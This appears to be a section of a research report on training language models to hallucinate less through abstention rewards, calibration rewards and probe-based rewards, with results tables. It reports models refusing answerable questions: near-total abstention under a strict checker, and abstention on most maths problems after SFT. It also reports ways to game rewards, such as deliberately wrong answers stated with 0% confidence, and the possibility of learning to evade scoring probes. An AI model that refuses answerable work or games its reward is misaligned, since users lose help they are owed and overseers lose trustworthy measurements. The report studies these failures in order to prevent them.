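With web pages, the three-valued reward produced about half as many wrong answers as the two-valued one, but accuracy was 3.7 points lower. Since the two versions differed only in the reward, this is strong evidence that the reward caused the difference. When the model answered from memory, the two-valued reward increased wrong answers from 44.5% to 57.2% because the model stopped abstaining. The share of wrong answers under the three-valued reward was 18.2% and 20.2% with two other grading models, compared with 19.4% with the original grader, so the result doesn't depend on one grader.

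Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If abstaining earns $a$, answering pays when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising it again to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points. A developer can therefore adjust the reward to suit how harmful errors are, but as the model grows more cautious, it loses more right answers for each wrong answer it avoids.

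The checker used in training also affects how often a model abstains. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based program, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and answered almost none correctly, probably because the program rejected right answers in unexpected wording. If a checker accepts only 60% of right answers, a model that is right 80% of the time is marked right only 48% of the time. Answering then scores −0.04 on average, slightly less than abstaining.

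### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right, leaving the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

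Suppose that the model states 70% confidence. A right answer earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong one earns −0.49. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the average reward is 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. Stating 95% for the same answers would lower it to about 0.43. In general, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

on average. The best confidence to state is $q = p$, and the reward is then $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

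Not every scoring rule has this second property. With the Brier term alone, a model could get the best possible score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding the reward for correctness prevents this with the Brier score but not with the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit. Under the logarithmic version, a model that is right half the time and reports 50% confidence would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0.

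Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. They removed some of the relevant passages, so the model couldn't always find the answer. The last column shows the average calibration error over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
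| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. It also made the model's confidence useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, which the correctness reward did not. On the other datasets, the correctness reward made calibration worse than in the base model, while the new reward roughly halved the base model's calibration error to 0.21. That error is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

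The model also averaged 249 tokens per question instead of 92, because it analysed its uncertainty before stating a percentage. Without the analysis, it used 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to write the same analysis, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### Rewards from probes

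Probes can score answers much more cheaply than a language model that searches the web. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used them to train Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro first labelled claims in Gemma's long answers using web searches. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to find claims and predict which were false. When a probe flags a claim, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes predict whether a retraction or correction deals with the error, and their predictions form part of the reward. Scoring 300 training steps this way cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

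The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but much of this did not come from training. The trained model made 10% fewer false claims on its own. Inserting retractions and corrections as the model wrote made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points. The retractions and corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13. The system also generated 32 candidates for each retraction or correction and used the probes to choose among them. Correcting flagged claims as the untrained model wrote reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

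Training against a signal can make it uninformative, because a model may learn to produce outputs that score well without improving in the way the signal was meant to measure. Prasad and colleagues took one precaution and ran several checks:

- During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could influence the score only through its text.
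- After training, the probes chose equally successful corrections whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's.
- Gemini, which judged the results with web searches, confirmed that false claims had fallen. It had also supplied the probes' training labels, so the probes and the evaluation could share some errors.
- Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original 63.6, so it had not improved by saying less. With them, the figure was 59.1.

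These checks are fairly good evidence that the probes remained useful through 360 training steps, though Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to evade them. In use, the false-claim probe caught only 56% of the false claims. The system corrected 22% of those it caught, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

### The price of fewer errors

The three-valued reward reduced accuracy more on datasets that the model had not trained on. Averaged over CRAG and three other datasets, with retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama model answered 44.4% of questions correctly and 18.8% incorrectly under the three-valued reward, compared with 52.2% and 47.7% under the two-valued one. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, the three-valued reward lowered the share of correct answers from 26.1% to 15.0%. If abstentions are worth nothing,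 the three-valued reward is better on average when a wrong answer does more than about 27% as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Training can also make a model abstain on questions it could answer. Wei and colleagues tested SFT in which the target answer was "I don't know" whenever none of 256 sampled answers was right. On school maths problems, which were not in the training data, the model then abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. A test with only difficult factual questions would not have shown this difference.

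KnowRL, another of the methods in the reproduction study, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 67%. Amatya and colleagues found that the released model abstained on most SimpleQA questions. KnowRL's reported score excluded abstentions, so abstaining could raise that score. Amatya and colleagues' version of a third method, FAITH, shortened long answers to one word, probably because it had been trained with short answers to trivia questions.

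Abstaining doesn't fill the gaps in a model's knowledge. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, tried to fill them by continuing to pretrain base models on facts, with DPO pairs that set each true answer against a falsehood to which the model gave a high probability. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on PopQA rose from 16.3% to 48.6%, compared with 38.5% after continued pretraining without the pairs. DPO alone lowered accuracy to 13.1%, and the researchers warn that DPO may lower the probability of the falsehood without raising that of the truth when the truth starts with a very low probability. This approach doesn't teach the model to recognise what it still doesn't know.

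### Wrong answers from leading models

Wei and colleagues also compared their method with two OpenAI models on the same four datasets. The percentages below follow from their published averages:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 66.7% | 32.7% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 28.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 50.7% | 28.6% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, three-valued reward | 50.9% | 21.0% | 28.1% |

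GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers than o3 and abstained more often. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the differences between gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini were in the same direction but much larger. The trained Llama model gave the fewest wrong answers, but GPT-5's accuracy was 14 points higher. Training reduced the Llama model's errors without lowering its accuracy, so the trade-off was milder than in the 8-billion-parameter model.

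OpenAI released o3 and GPT-5 in 2025, so these rates may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The comparison also can't show which training changes made GPT-5 abstain more than o3.
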